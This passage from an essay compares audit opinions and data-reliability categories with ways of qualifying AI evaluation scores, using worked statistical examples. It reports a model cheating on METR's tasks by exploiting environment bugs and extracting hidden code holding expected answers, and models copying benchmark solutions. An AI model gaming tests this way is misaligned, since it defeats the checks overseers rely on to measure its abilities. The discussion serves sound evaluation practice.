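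In the next section, the auditor fills in four blanks: what the company disclosed, what the auditor couldn't get evidence about, why, and which figures might need adjusting as a result. Suppose the company reported using 5 million cubic meters of water at 20 plants, and a flood destroyed the meter records of one plant that accounted for 8% of the total. The auditor would name the plant, cite the flood, and state that it could not determine whether the plant's figure of 400,000 cubic meters needed adjusting.

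If the flood had destroyed most of the company's sustainability records, the auditor would have had to disclaim. In the IAASB's sample disclaimer, the auditors begin by stating that they "were engaged to conduct" the work, whereas in the other samples they state that they "have conducted" it. The disclaimer also leaves out the summary of the work done, which seems sensible because a list of completed tests could suggest support that the auditor has just declined to give.

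The auditor in the qualified sample report also says it studied the company's controls to plan its tests, not to give an opinion on them. A reader of that report, or of a clean one like it, would learn how far to trust the figures but not how well the company controls its data.

### A material weakness with a clean opinion on the accounts

Under PCAOB rules, an auditor can give separate opinions on a company's accounts and on its controls over financial reporting. A clean opinion on the accounts alongside an adverse opinion on the controls is the closest parallel in auditing to a plausible score from a weakly controlled pipeline.

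A material weakness is a failing in controls, or a combination of failings, that leaves a reasonable possibility that the company will not prevent or detect a material error in time. The auditor judges its severity by how likely such an error is and how large it could be. A single material weakness requires an adverse opinion on the controls, and the auditor cannot give an "except for" opinion instead. If the auditor's work is restricted, the auditor must disclaim an opinion or withdraw. The PCAOB's earlier *Auditing Standard No. 5* (2007) took effect for financial years ending on or after November 15, 2007. Amendments that take effect on December 15, 2026, change a paragraph on planning and add a new final paragraph, but they don't change the definition of a material weakness.

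Suppose a company's accounts show $30 million in unpaid customer invoices, and one employee can create, change and approve an invoice without anyone else seeing it. The auditor concludes that this is a material weakness and gives an adverse opinion on the controls. To audit the accounts, the auditor assumes that the controls would catch nothing and tests the $30 million directly, for example by writing to customers to confirm what they owe, matching invoices to shipping records, and checking whether payments arrived later. If the evidence supports the $30 million and the rest of the accounts are sound, the auditor can give a clean opinion on the accounts, but must disclose whether the adverse opinion on controls affected it.

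The reasoning becomes clearer with the three kinds of risk that the AUASB describes. Inherent risk (I) is the chance that a material error arises in the first place. Control risk (C) is the chance that the company's controls miss it, and detection risk (D) is the chance that the auditor's own tests miss it too. If these were simple probabilities, the chance of an error getting past everyone would be

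R = I × C × D

Suppose the auditor wants R to be no more than 5%, and I is 50%. If the controls miss one error in five, C is 20% and D can be as high as 50%. If the controls catch nothing, C is 100% and D can be no more than 10%. The auditor's tests must then catch nine errors in ten instead of one in two, which requires more tests, better tests or both. In practice, auditors treat these risks as matters of judgment and don't expect to measure them precisely.

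PCAOB rules require auditors to do some direct testing of every important part of the accounts, however good the controls are.

Sometimes the direct tests find a material error. If the company corrects it before publishing, the accounts can still receive a clean opinion. But if the company's own controls would have missed the error, the auditor has to treat it as a sign of a material weakness in those controls.

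The weakness still matters after a clean opinion, because the auditor's extra tests covered only one set of accounts and the company will prepare its next quarterly figures with the same controls. The PCAOB's definition covers interim accounts as well as annual ones, so the adverse opinion is a useful warning about figures that nobody has yet tested so thoroughly.

### When direct testing cannot replace controls

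Direct testing worked in the invoice example because customers and shipping companies had their own records. Some figures can't be checked against outside records. GAO's *Assessing Data Reliability* (2019), a guide for government auditors, notes that original documents may have been destroyed, or may never have existed if staff typed the data straight into a computer. Auditors may then have to rely more on other tests of the data and on the system's controls. Under ISAE 3000, an auditor seeking reasonable assurance must test the controls when other tests alone can't provide enough evidence.

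If those controls turn out to be weak, the auditor can't reach a clean opinion through extra testing, because there is nothing independent to test the accounts against. The auditor has to give a qualified conclusion or a disclaimer, or withdraw.

Missing entries are especially difficult to audit. GAO explains that an auditor can look for false entries by tracing database entries back to their original documents, but to find omissions, the auditor has to start from the documents and check that each one reached the database. If a company never documented or recorded a sale, neither method will find it. The maximum size of the error is also harder to establish. The PCAOB notes that a company can generally overstate an amount by no more than the amount it recorded, but an understatement could be larger.

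Direct testing also fails when the auditor needed to observe something that is already over, such as a physical process completed before the engagement began. AI evaluations have the same limit. Liu could regrade HAL's ungraded episodes only because the archive had kept the agents' actions.

### Findings without an opinion

In an agreed-upon procedures engagement, an auditor checks a few specific things without judging the whole. The auditor agrees on the steps with the client, and sometimes with other interested parties, then carries them out and reports the facts. The auditor might write, "We compared 60 randomly chosen entries with their receipts, and 58 agreed," but would give no opinion on whether the other entries are right or whether 60 was enough.

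ISAE 3000 excludes agreed-upon procedures from its definition of assurance. The AUASB explains that in an assurance engagement, the auditor decides what to test and may have to do more if something unexpected turns up. In an agreed-upon procedures engagement, others help to choose the tests, and readers have to decide what the findings mean.

This makes the arrangement useful when a figure can't support an opinion. A company with bad records can still learn, and tell others, how many of 60 entries matched. But a client who knows where the problems are could choose tests that avoid them, and the report would still be accurate. Readers may also take a run of good results as approval from the auditor. Even if all 60 entries had matched, the true error rate could be about 5%, because at that rate a random sample of 60 would contain no errors about one time in twenty. That calculation also covers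 only the errors that the chosen test can find.

### GAO's categories of data reliability

Government auditors often need to use someone else's data as evidence in their reports. GAO defines reliable data as applicable to the audit's purpose and sufficiently complete and accurate. Auditors judge only the data they need for a particular purpose, not the whole database. For instance, an auditor assessing whether charities could cope with a disaster may only need to know that they can shelter 400,000 to 500,000 people. The same data might be too rough for a question that required an exact number.

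How much auditors check depends on how important the data are to the report, how strong the other evidence is, and how much harm an error could cause. They usually begin by interviewing people who know the data, reading the documentation and running basic tests. These tests include comparing the number of records with the agency's own total, looking for missing values and duplicates, and checking the computer's calculations. If doubts remain, auditors can estimate the error rate by tracing a random sample of records to the original documents.

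The auditors then choose one of three categories:

- **Sufficiently reliable:** The errors and omissions are acceptable for the purpose, and using the data is not expected to lead to a wrong message. The data may still contain errors, as long as they wouldn't make a reasonable person who knew of them doubt the finding.
- **Not sufficiently reliable:** The errors or omissions are too serious for the purpose, or using the data would probably lead to a wrong message.
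- **Undetermined reliability:** The auditors have questions they can't resolve, or too little information to judge, perhaps because the owner denied access or deleted the original files.

An older guide, GAO's *Assessing Reliability*, had the same three categories. The second resembles an adverse conclusion and the third a disclaimer. An auditor reporting under ISAE 3000 is judging someone else's report, but GAO's auditors are writing their own and can change how they use a number. They might replace an exact count with "about 100,000 students" or, if they know some records are missing, write "at least $430,000 in spending". They can also narrow the question or look for other evidence.

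GAO allows auditors to use data from the two weaker categories only after consulting management and finding a compelling reason. They must then make the limitations clear. If the data's reliability is undetermined, they must also explain why they used the data, for example because there was good supporting evidence or because the data served only as a general indicator. The person who requested the audit can't decide this for them, and poor planning is not an acceptable reason to use the data.

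These categories are useful because they separate bad data from data that nobody could check. They also depend heavily on judgment, and auditors have had enough trouble applying them consistently to want more guidance. FAEC's *Assessing Data Reliability* (2021), a white paper from a council of US federal audit executives, followed a July 2019 survey in which senior audit staff identified data reliability as an area of concern.

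### Publishing a statistic without accreditation

In the UK, the Office for Statistics Regulation checks official statistics against a code of practice and accredits those that meet it. A government body can keep publishing a statistic that has lost its accreditation, but without the regulator's confirmation that it fully meets the code.

This happened to the Labour Force Survey, the household survey behind the UK's unemployment rate. By 2023, fewer than one in five sampled households were taking part. That October, the Office for National Statistics (ONS) suspended the survey's main estimates and published substitutes based on payroll tax records and benefit claims. The survey's estimates returned in February 2024, without accreditation and labelled "official statistics in development". The ONS advised users to treat changes in them with caution and to look at other sources too.

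A low response rate increases sampling error, which statisticians can calculate. It also leaves more room for bias, because the people who respond may differ from those who don't. Let r be the share who respond, and let u₁ and u₂ be the unemployment rates among those who do and don't respond. The error from looking only at respondents is

(1 − r)(u₁ − u₂)

If the two rates differ by one percentage point, the error is 0.4 points when 60% respond and 0.8 points when 20% do. Statisticians can reduce it by giving more weight to groups that respond less often, but they can't observe u₂ directly, so they don't know how much error remains.

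This is also why the British case differs from a US audit that gives an adverse opinion on controls and a clean opinion on the accounts. The US auditor can give the clean opinion because extra tests supported the figures. Nobody could support the unemployment rate that way without finding out about the people who hadn't answered the survey. The ONS still had a good reason to publish the rate, because payroll records leave out the self-employed and people who are looking for work, and an uncertain estimate with a clear label was probably more useful than none.

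### Whether readers notice, and the problem of routine wording

Auditors have rules meant to make a qualification hard to miss. Under ISAE 3000, they must keep the conclusion clearly separate from other comments, and they can't use a symbol, such as a seal, without a readily available written report. They also can't describe the criteria in vague phrases such as "in substantial compliance", which may mislead readers. In the IAASB sample, the qualified opinion comes first, under a heading that contains the word "Qualified". But these rules only control what auditors write, so they are not evidence that readers understand the qualification.

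The Labour Force Survey provides some evidence that a qualification can change how expert users treat a figure. The Bank of England's interest rate committee commented publicly on the uncertainty in the survey's estimates and considered a wider range of indicators, although the Bank would probably have noticed the falling response rate without any change of label. The example provides little evidence about people who see the unemployment rate in a headline, where the label may not appear.

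A common objection to qualifications is that they turn into routine wording that nobody reads, and some warnings are routine by design. Every auditor's report on controls under PCAOB rules must include a paragraph explaining that controls may fail to prevent or detect errors, even when the auditor has found nothing wrong. A reader who has seen that paragraph in twenty clean reports has no reason to pay attention to it in the next one. The standard sentence in a limited assurance report is also easy to ignore, because it stays the same however much work the auditor did.

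The IAASB's staff worried that auditors would copy the text of their samples, so they gave only the general structure for some sections that depend on the particular engagement. Qualified conclusions also have some protection against this, because auditors can use them only for a material problem and have to describe it, but that doesn't help with the standard warnings that appear in every report.

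A qualified conclusion can become routine if its wording is vague. "Some records were unavailable" could appear in almost any company's report, whereas "we could not check 8% of reported water use because a flood destroyed one plant's records" gives the size and cause of a specific gap. GAO similarly suggests that a note to a table could give the amount of missing data and its possible effect on the results. It also advises auditors to consider making such information more prominent when the data carry more risk.

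## How to qualify an AI evaluation score

AI evaluators have no shared set of conclusions like the one auditors use. When they doubt a figure, they write their own warning, as METR, ARC Prize, Epoch AI and OpenAI have all done for well-known evaluations. None of them used audit terms, so matching their warnings to audit conclusions requires interpretation. The comparison is still useful because it shows which facts are missing from each warning.

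### Warnings that evaluators have published

In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run on the same agent harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The model's 50% time horizon depended so much on how METR counted these attempts that it published three figures (METR, 2026).

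| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| **Count it as failure** (METR's standard method) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| **Discard the attempts** | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| **Count it as success** | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that reveal most about a strong model, so it was not a neutral choice. The upper end of that interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

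This comes close to a disclaimer of conclusion, although auditors don't usually disclaim because of a problem like METR's. METR had the records and a standard rule for cheating, but it didn't trust the number the rule produced. It also still reached a conclusion about risk, judging from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend in AI capabilities that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of existing models and could not fully automate AI research. Auditors may also turn to other evidence when one test fails, but METR's other evidence was fairly weak because the benchmark scores came from OpenAI and a trend can't rule out a model that departs from it.

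ARC Prize published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of turn-based games whose rules the player has to work out. Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, in which a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. It scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the Standard harness compares all models under the same minimal conditions, while the Provider Adapter tests how well a model does with features its own provider designed.

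Neither score is an error. The nearest audit equivalent is two clean conclusions, each under its own criteria, with an emphasis of matter explaining the difference. However, an auditor is independent of whoever calculated the figure, whereas ARC Prize wrote the criteria, ran the tests and vouched for the results. The harness name is also not enough to identify a score, because the reasoning setting can change the result. Both figures are the best of six settings, which ranged from 96.7% to 99.9% with the Provider Adapter and from 17.5% to 62.7% with the Standard harness.

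Epoch AI still publishes benchmark scores on its *SWE-bench Verified* page, which carries the label "Flawed" at the top. The label resembles GAO's category "not sufficiently reliable", but GAO's auditors judge data for a particular purpose and have to explain the limitations. Epoch doesn't define the label there or specify whether it refers to faulty tests, leaked answers or both. The page also still gives an older estimate that 5% to 10% of the items are faulty, although OpenAI's audit put the figure at about 16%.

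The same page handles a smaller problem much better. Epoch AI leaves out 16 of the 500 items because they don't run reliably on its systems. This could raise a model's score by at most 3.2 points (16/500), if the model solved every other item and none of these. Epoch AI expects a far smaller effect because models have solved 11 of the 16 in other runs, and removing such items from one model's published results changed its score by only 0.1 points. Unlike the word "Flawed", these figures let readers decide whether the problem matters to them.

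OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro because it had found serious faults in a large share of the tasks. In audit terms, this is closest to an adverse conclusion, but it was about the benchmark, and OpenAI didn't correct any scores. OpenAI also lacks an auditor's independence, because it develops models that compete on the benchmark.

Readers can't easily correct the scores. OpenAI notes that frontier models had reached 80.3% on the public tasks. If 30% of the tasks are broken, even a model that passed every sound task would need to pass about a third of the broken ones to score that high. Some broken tasks reject correct work and others accept incomplete work, so no simple adjustment would give the right score.

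### A worked example

In an invented example, a developer will add safeguards if a model can complete at least 50% of a certain class of hacking tasks. Evaluators run 200 episodes, each on a different task, and the harness reports a score of 33%. An engineer then reconciles the counts and finds that the grader marked only 120 episodes, of which 66 passed, and that the harness had stored the other 80 as failures.

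The reported score counts all 80 as real failures:

66/200 = 33%

Leaving them out gives a score above the threshold:

66/120 = 55%

This assumes that the ungraded episodes succeeded as often as the graded ones, and nobody has evidence for that. Whatever kept an episode from the grader may also have affected how well the model did. Without that assumption, the evaluators know only that the success rate is at least 33%, if all 80 episodes failed, and at most

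(66 + 80)/200 = 73%

The evaluators saved the model's actions, so they can regrade the missing episodes. They don't have time for all of them, so they choose 40 of the 80 at random and find 10 passes. At that rate, 20 of the 80 would pass, and the estimate for the whole set is

(66 + 20)/200 = 43%

The other 40 episodes are still ungraded, so the 25% pass rate among the 80 is uncertain. Its standard error is

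√(0.25 × 0.75/40 × (1 − 40/80)) ≈ 0.048

The factor (1 − 40/80) is there because the evaluators have already regraded half of the episodes in question. If they had regraded all 80, it would be zero. The 80 episodes make up 40% of the total, so the 95% margin on the overall estimate is

1.96 × 0.4 × 0.048 ≈ 0.038, or 3.8 percentage points

The success rate in these 200 episodes was therefore probably between 39% and 47%. The evaluators have found 76 passes, so the rate is certainly at least 38%, and the original 33% is wrong. The rate can be at most 58%, which would require all of the last 40 episodes to have passed.

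The developer's threshold concerns hacking tasks of this kind in general, and these 200 tasks are only a sample of them. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, distinguish "benchmark accuracy", which is performance on a fixed set of items, from "generalized accuracy", which is performance on all similar items. The usual standard error gives valid intervals for generalized accuracy but overstates the uncertainty in benchmark accuracy, according to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of their work. For 200 independent episodes, it is

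√(0.43 × 0.57/200) ≈ 0.035

The regrading contributes a standard error of 0.4 × 0.048, or about 0.019. The variances (the squares of the standard errors) add up, so the total margin is

1.96 × √(0.035² + 0.019²) ≈ 0.078, or 7.8 percentage points

The 95% interval runs from about 35% to 51%, which reaches the danger threshold of 50%.

Regrading the last 40 episodes would narrow the interval only a little, to about 36% to 50% if they passed at the same rate, because most of the uncertainty comes from the small number of tasks. With 800 fully graded tasks and the same success rate, the interval would be about 40% to 46%, and the developer could be much more confident that the model is below the threshold.

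The result is so close to the threshold that an ordinary statistical choice can change the answer. A 95% interval allows a 2.5% risk of error at each end. If the evaluators cared only about the upper end, they could allow the whole 5% there, and the upper limit would fall to 49.6%. Either choice is defensible if the evaluators make it before they see the results.

The calculation also assumes that the episodes are independent, which they often aren't. METR runs each task six times, and it reports that on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third. An evaluator learns almost nothing new from another attempt at one of those tasks. Suppose the 200 episodes in the example were four attempts at each of 50 tasks, and the results of any two attempts at the same task had a correlation of 0.5. The sampling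 variance would be 1 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.5 times as large, and the total margin would grow from 7.8 to about 11.5 points.

Finally, the regrading may be wrong, since even Liu's replays of graded episodes did not always match the recorded scores. The evaluators in the example should also regrade some of the 120 marked episodes and report how often the two results match.

### Wording for the figure and the controls

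A suitable statement can draw on several sources. Liu recommends publishing the graded fraction, the IAASB's samples supply the "except for" wording, and the PCAOB's rules separate the opinion on the accounts from the opinion on the controls. The table adapts these ideas to the invented example, but no standard-setter has endorsed its wording for AI scores.

| Stage | On the figure | On the controls |
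|---|---|---|
| **Counts reconciled, nothing regraded** (disclaimer) | "We cannot give a success rate. The grader marked 120 of 200 episodes and passed 66. Depending on the other 80, the rate in these episodes was between 33% and 73%." | "The harness stored ungraded episodes as failures, and no automatic check detected this. We consider this a material weakness." |
| **40 of the 80 regraded** (adverse on the old figure, qualified on the new one) | "Our earlier figure of 33% was wrong. Except for the possible effect of 40 episodes that we have not regraded, we estimate that 43% of the 200 episodes succeeded (95% interval 39% to 47%)." | "The weakness remains. Scores from earlier runs of this harness may have the same error." |
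| **Result compared with the threshold** (no conclusion that the model is below it) | "For similar tasks, we estimate a success rate of 43% (95% interval 35% to 51%). This does not show that the model is below the 50% threshold." | "The harness now stops if an episode does not reach the grader. We have not yet tested this change." |
| **All 80 regraded, with 20 passes, and the grader checked** (clean on these episodes) | "The model succeeded in 86 of 200 episodes, or 43%. For similar tasks, the 95% interval is 36% to 50%." | "We planted 20 faults of this kind, and the new check caught all of them. We have not tested the harness for other faults." |

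The corrected score and the problem with the harness need separate sentences because regrading corrects one score without fixing the harness. If the evaluators published only the corrected 43%, readers would have no reason to doubt last month's score for another model, which came from the same harness.

Epoch AI makes a similar distinction in its general description of its benchmarking. It is confident that its own evaluation results are accurate but advises caution in interpreting them, and it warns that it knows less about scores from outside sources. This is helpful, but Epoch bases its confidence on having run the evaluations itself with documented settings, and HAL's team could have given the same reason before Liu's audit. A statement about controls is much more convincing if it reports a test of them.

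A qualification should also specify which use of the score it affects. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyses METR's data, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. A consistent error in those times could move a model's time horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time for horizons changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If this is right, someone studying the pace of progress can rely on METR's chart more than someone who needs to know whether one model has passed a 10-hour limit.

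This informal analysis covered one source of error and could not test whether METR had used stronger people on the harder tasks, which might affect the trend. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questions whether equal multiples of a time horizon mean equal progress. In Fithian's model, tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are all about equally difficult for an AI, so going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Fithian suggests reading time horizons together with diagnostic plots, which would show where the estimate is weak.

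### Why the direction of an error matters

Even a faulty score can sometimes support a firm conclusion if the evaluator knows which way the error pushes it. Suppose that 104 of the 120 graded episodes in the example had passed. Even if the other 80 had all failed, the model would have succeeded in 52% of the episodes, so its success rate on this test would be above 50% regardless of the regrading results.

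With 66 passes, the same reasoning shows only that the rate was at least 33%. The true rate could be well above 33%, so this lower bound doesn't show that the model is below 50%. To show that a dangerous capability is absent, evaluators need an upper bound below the threshold, but the upper bound before regrading was 73%.

The table sets out what a score can show when the direction of the error is known. It leaves sampling error aside.

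| Effect of the error | Score at or above the danger threshold | Score below the danger threshold |
|---|---|---|
| **Makes the score too low**, as when ungraded episodes count as failures | The model has the capability | Inconclusive |
| **Makes the score too high**, as when answers have leaked | Inconclusive | The model did not show the capability under these test conditions |
| **Unknown, or in both directions** | Inconclusive without a limit on the size of the error | Inconclusive without a limit on the size of the error |

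HAL notes that Generalist's scores are a lower bound. This helps a buyer who wants an agent that can do at least that well, but it wouldn't help a regulator who wants to know that an agent cannot do something.

METR's standard figure for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.3 hours, counts cheating as failure. It is probably too low, because a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to solve it honestly, so a developer that wants to rule out a dangerous capability shouldn't rely on it alone. Counting cheating as success probably gives too high a figure. A model that extracts hidden code has failed the programming task but shown some skill at getting around restrictions, so evaluators should also report such attempts to whoever is assessing its hacking ability.

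Upper bounds on a model's ability are becoming harder to establish. A test can provide one only if it contains tasks that the model fails. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*), and METR's interval for it ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR has since added a notice to its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

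The width of an interval matters less than whether its upper end would change the decision. METR had an easier job with an older model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range of 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. The range was wide, but even its upper end fit the existing trend, and METR judged the model a low-risk improvement on earlier ones.

### Publishing with a qualification or withholding the score

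The best argument for withholding a doubtful score is that people repeat the number without the warning. After GPT-6 Astra's release, many reports compared its 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's figure came from the Provider Adapter harness and Sol's from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%. TNW admits in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own launch coverage made the same comparison without a caveat. ARC Prize had labeled both scores clearly, but the introduction to OpenAI's launch announcement gave the 99.9% without naming the harness.

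METR's policy is to publish a time horizon on its public chart once the model is public and METR has an estimate it can stand behind. This protects readers from bad numbers, but they can't tell from a missing figure whether METR tried and failed to measure the model or never tried. In the summer of 2026, METR listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the recent models without a figure, and explained that it sometimes skips models because it has limited capacity.

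A chart that shows only trustworthy figures may also leave out the models that people most need to know about for safety, because METR's tasks are least reliable for the strongest models. METR avoided this with GPT-5.6 Sol by publishing the failed measurement separately. Readers got no usable time horizon, but they learned that the model cheated unusually often and that the standard tasks could no longer measure it well.

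Withholding a doubtful score from a sales page or a leaderboard does little harm, and Artificial Analysis had good reason to drop SWE-bench Pro when it found that some models were copying solutions from the projects' histories. The case for publishing is much stronger in a safety evaluation, because people may take a missing score to mean that the test found nothing. The evaluator should at least publish the counts, the cause of the problem and the range of possible scores.

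Evaluators can also make a qualification harder to omit by including it in the score or its name. A newspaper can easily shorten "43%, subject to a qualification" to "43%", but if the score is reported as "33% to 73%", repeating it gives readers some idea of the uncertainty. ARC Prize could likewise put the harness in the name of the score, as in "ARC-AGI-3 Standard".

Evaluators can warn readers that scores are doubtful before a correction is ready. Epoch AI posted its notice about FrontierMath a month before the corrected version came out, saying it believed most of the flagged errors were real. During that month, readers knew the old scores were doubtful but not how far off they were, which is better than relying on them without any warning.

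### Scores without agreed criteria

Audit conclusions depend on criteria, such as the accounting rules for calculating a company's profit. AI evaluators often have no equivalent criteria, so one could object that words such as "qualified" and "adverse" would make their judgments sound more precise than they are.

Shiraishi writes in *Classifying and rating AI benchmarks* that there is no single way to measure how effective an AI benchmark is. Stanford HAI's *What Makes A Good AI Benchmark* (2024) describes research that rated 24 benchmarks on 46 criteria the researchers developed themselves. Most benchmarks scored highest on design and lowest on implementation, the stage at which evaluators turn the design into working software and data. Having two rating schemes is helpful, but it also shows that people have not agreed on one.

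Organizations can also disagree about the conditions of a test. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) challenged ARC Prize's official harness. The two settings let GPT-5.6 Sol keep its earlier reasoning and condense long conversations. An auditor could confirm that each organization calculated its score correctly under its own rules, but couldn't settle which score represented the model.

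Evaluators can still qualify a conclusion without agreement across the field, as long as they state before the test what counts as success, how they will treat cheating and ungraded episodes, and which model settings apply. Someone else can then check whether the score follows those rules. In the invented example, the harness recorded 80 failures without grading them, and a reader can see this without a theory of hacking ability. Most of the errors in HAL were of this kind, so the lack of agreed criteria doesn't justify reporting the affected scores without qualification.

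The objection is stronger for open-ended work, which METR has begun to test (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). In one task, models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers to score. METR's employees didn't consider any of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Other experts might have disagreed about some of them. Unless evaluators measure how often independent judges agree, they should report such a result in the style of agreed-upon procedures, stating who judged what and what they decided without drawing a conclusion about the model's general ability.

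Safety thresholds can be just as hard to assess. Anthropic set one at the point where its AI speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one. In August 2026 the company said it didn't believe its models had reached this point. METR then spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives METR's estimate that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

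The interval includes 2, so the estimate doesn't establish whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold. It's also unclear whether rising benchmark scores are the right measure of progress. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, reports METR's best guess that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up. If only that part counts, 1.9 falls to about 1.7 (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). But Anthropic's researchers may already have had some help from AI before October 2025, in which case a comparison with that period understates AI's total effect. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who thought the threshold had apparently been crossed already.

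In the public report, Anthropic removed much of METR's reasoning about what caused the speed-up, including most of the evidence METR found most convincing. A suitable statement about the figure would be "The evidence does not show that Anthropic is below its threshold, and whether it is depends on how it measures progress." A separate sentence should warn that these omissions prevent outsiders from checking how much of the speed-up came from AI.

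## Certification by third parties and legal duties

The warnings from METR, ARC Prize and Epoch AI concerned tests they had run or hosted themselves. A certificate would instead come from a third party that had checked the work. It could cover one score, the pipeline that produced it, or the organization that runs the pipeline.

A certificate for one score might state that an auditor reconciled the counts and regraded a sample of the outputs. It would support only that score. To certify a pipeline, an auditor would test the harness, grader and controls, perhaps by planting faults. The result would help support every score from the same version of the code, but versions can be short-lived, as they were for Gilda and Gilda's harness. A certificate for an organization would cover its procedures, such as having a second person approve changes to a grader. This certificate could last longest because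 procedures change slowly, but a company with good procedures can still publish a wrong score.

### Precedents from computer benchmarks

Computer makers have advertised benchmark scores for decades, and their industry bodies have developed several ways to check them.

The Transaction Processing Performance Council (TPC) publishes benchmarks for database systems. Before a company can publish a result on one of the main benchmarks, it must hire a TPC-certified auditor. The auditor checks the setup and measurements against the benchmark's rules, including whether the database keeps its data after a crash. The company must also publish a full disclosure report with enough detail for a customer to repeat the test. The company pays the auditor, who may not gain anything else from the result.

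The Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), best known for its tests of processor speed, also acts on results after they are published. In early 2024 it marked more than 2,600 results for Intel processors as non-compliant. SPEC had concluded that Intel's compiler, which turns source code into processor instructions, used advance knowledge of one test program to make that program run faster. SPEC's reports list the compiler version used for each result, so one fault can be traced to thousands of scores.

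Entrants in MLPerf, a set of speed tests for AI hardware run by the industry group MLCommons, submit code and logs along with their scores. Other entrants can object before MLCommons publishes the results. Rivals have the skill and motive to find faults, but less reason to object to a shortcut they all use.

AI evaluators could copy much of this. HAL's archives held most of what a full disclosure report would need, but nobody had to audit them before the scores appeared. A buyer who doubts a speed test can often repeat it on the same hardware, but nobody outside the company can rerun a hosted model once it is withdrawn, so an auditor of AI scores needs to see the records early or be sure that someone is keeping them.

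### What outside assessors would check

AI developers already work with outside assessors in several ways. A 2025 report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, distinguishes between checking a developer's own evaluations, testing the model with new methods, and supplying expertise the developer lacks. Only the first directly addresses whether the developer produced its score correctly.

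Even a check of the developer's own evaluations may not involve running them. In a methodology review, assessors study the design of the test, and the Forum acknowledges that this can't catch implementation errors. Assessors who certified HAL on the basis of such a review would probably have missed all three of its errors. In a replication, assessors repeat the evaluation by following its documentation, which can expose coding errors and biased scoring. They usually replicate results that are surprising, important for safety or close to a threshold. This is sensible when time is limited, but it tends to miss errors that produce an unremarkable score.

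The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organizations, developed a standard for this kind of work called AEF-1. It covers evaluators' access, conflicts of interest, control over their methods, reporting, and handling of sensitive information. SecureBio, a member, applies it by asking developers for versions of a model without safety filters and by stating publicly when its access was inadequate. These rules make it harder for a developer to influence the result. But SecureBio's account of them includes no requirement to reconcile counts or test the harness, so an independent evaluator could follow them and still lose half of its episodes.

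A more ambitious proposal, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), would have auditors examine a company's safety and security practices as a whole. It defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), compared with two levels of assurance in accounting. The table lists the parts relevant to evaluation data.

| Level | Time and access | Work on evaluation data | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
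| **AAL-1** | A few weeks to a few months, with remote access to several versions of a model and a few internal documents | Auditors run their own tests and take most of the company's statements on trust | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| **AAL-2** | At least several months, with samples of testing logs and staff interviews | Auditors repeat a sample of the company's evaluations and look for cherry-picked results | $1 million or more |
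| **AAL-3** | Several years, with full access to all models and the authority to examine any system | Auditors monitor continuously and receive detailed logs with cryptographic provenance | Several million dollars a year |
| **AAL-4** | Continuous, with logs that reveal tampering and inspections at short notice | Several independent teams look for hidden or altered records | Several million dollars a year |

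An AAL-1 audit would provide little evidence about the developer's pipeline, because its conclusion rests mostly on the auditors' own tests. If the auditors' harness failed and scored every attempt as zero, they could truthfully report that they had found no evidence of a dangerous capability. Someone would therefore need to check the auditors' pipeline too.

At AAL-2, auditors repeat some of the company's evaluations, and the value of this depends on how many they choose. Suppose a company has run 40 evaluations, 4 of them with faulty pipelines, and the auditors repeat 5 at random. The chance that they choose none of the faulty ones is

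(36/40) × (35/39) × (34/38) × (33/37) × (32/36) ≈ 57%

They would have to repeat 21 of the 40 evaluations to bring this chance below 5%. Rerunning the company's code would also not be enough, since a second run can repeat the original fault. Regrading a few outputs from all 40 evaluations by hand would probably catch more errors than fully rerunning five.

AAL-3 and AAL-4 mainly add protection against deception, such as secret training runs and altered logs. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible. Auditors may not need either level to find honest mistakes in data handling. Liu, working alone from public records, found HAL's errors. A company that wants to know whether its scores are right would probably learn more from a month spent examining its ordinary logs than from tamper-proof hardware.

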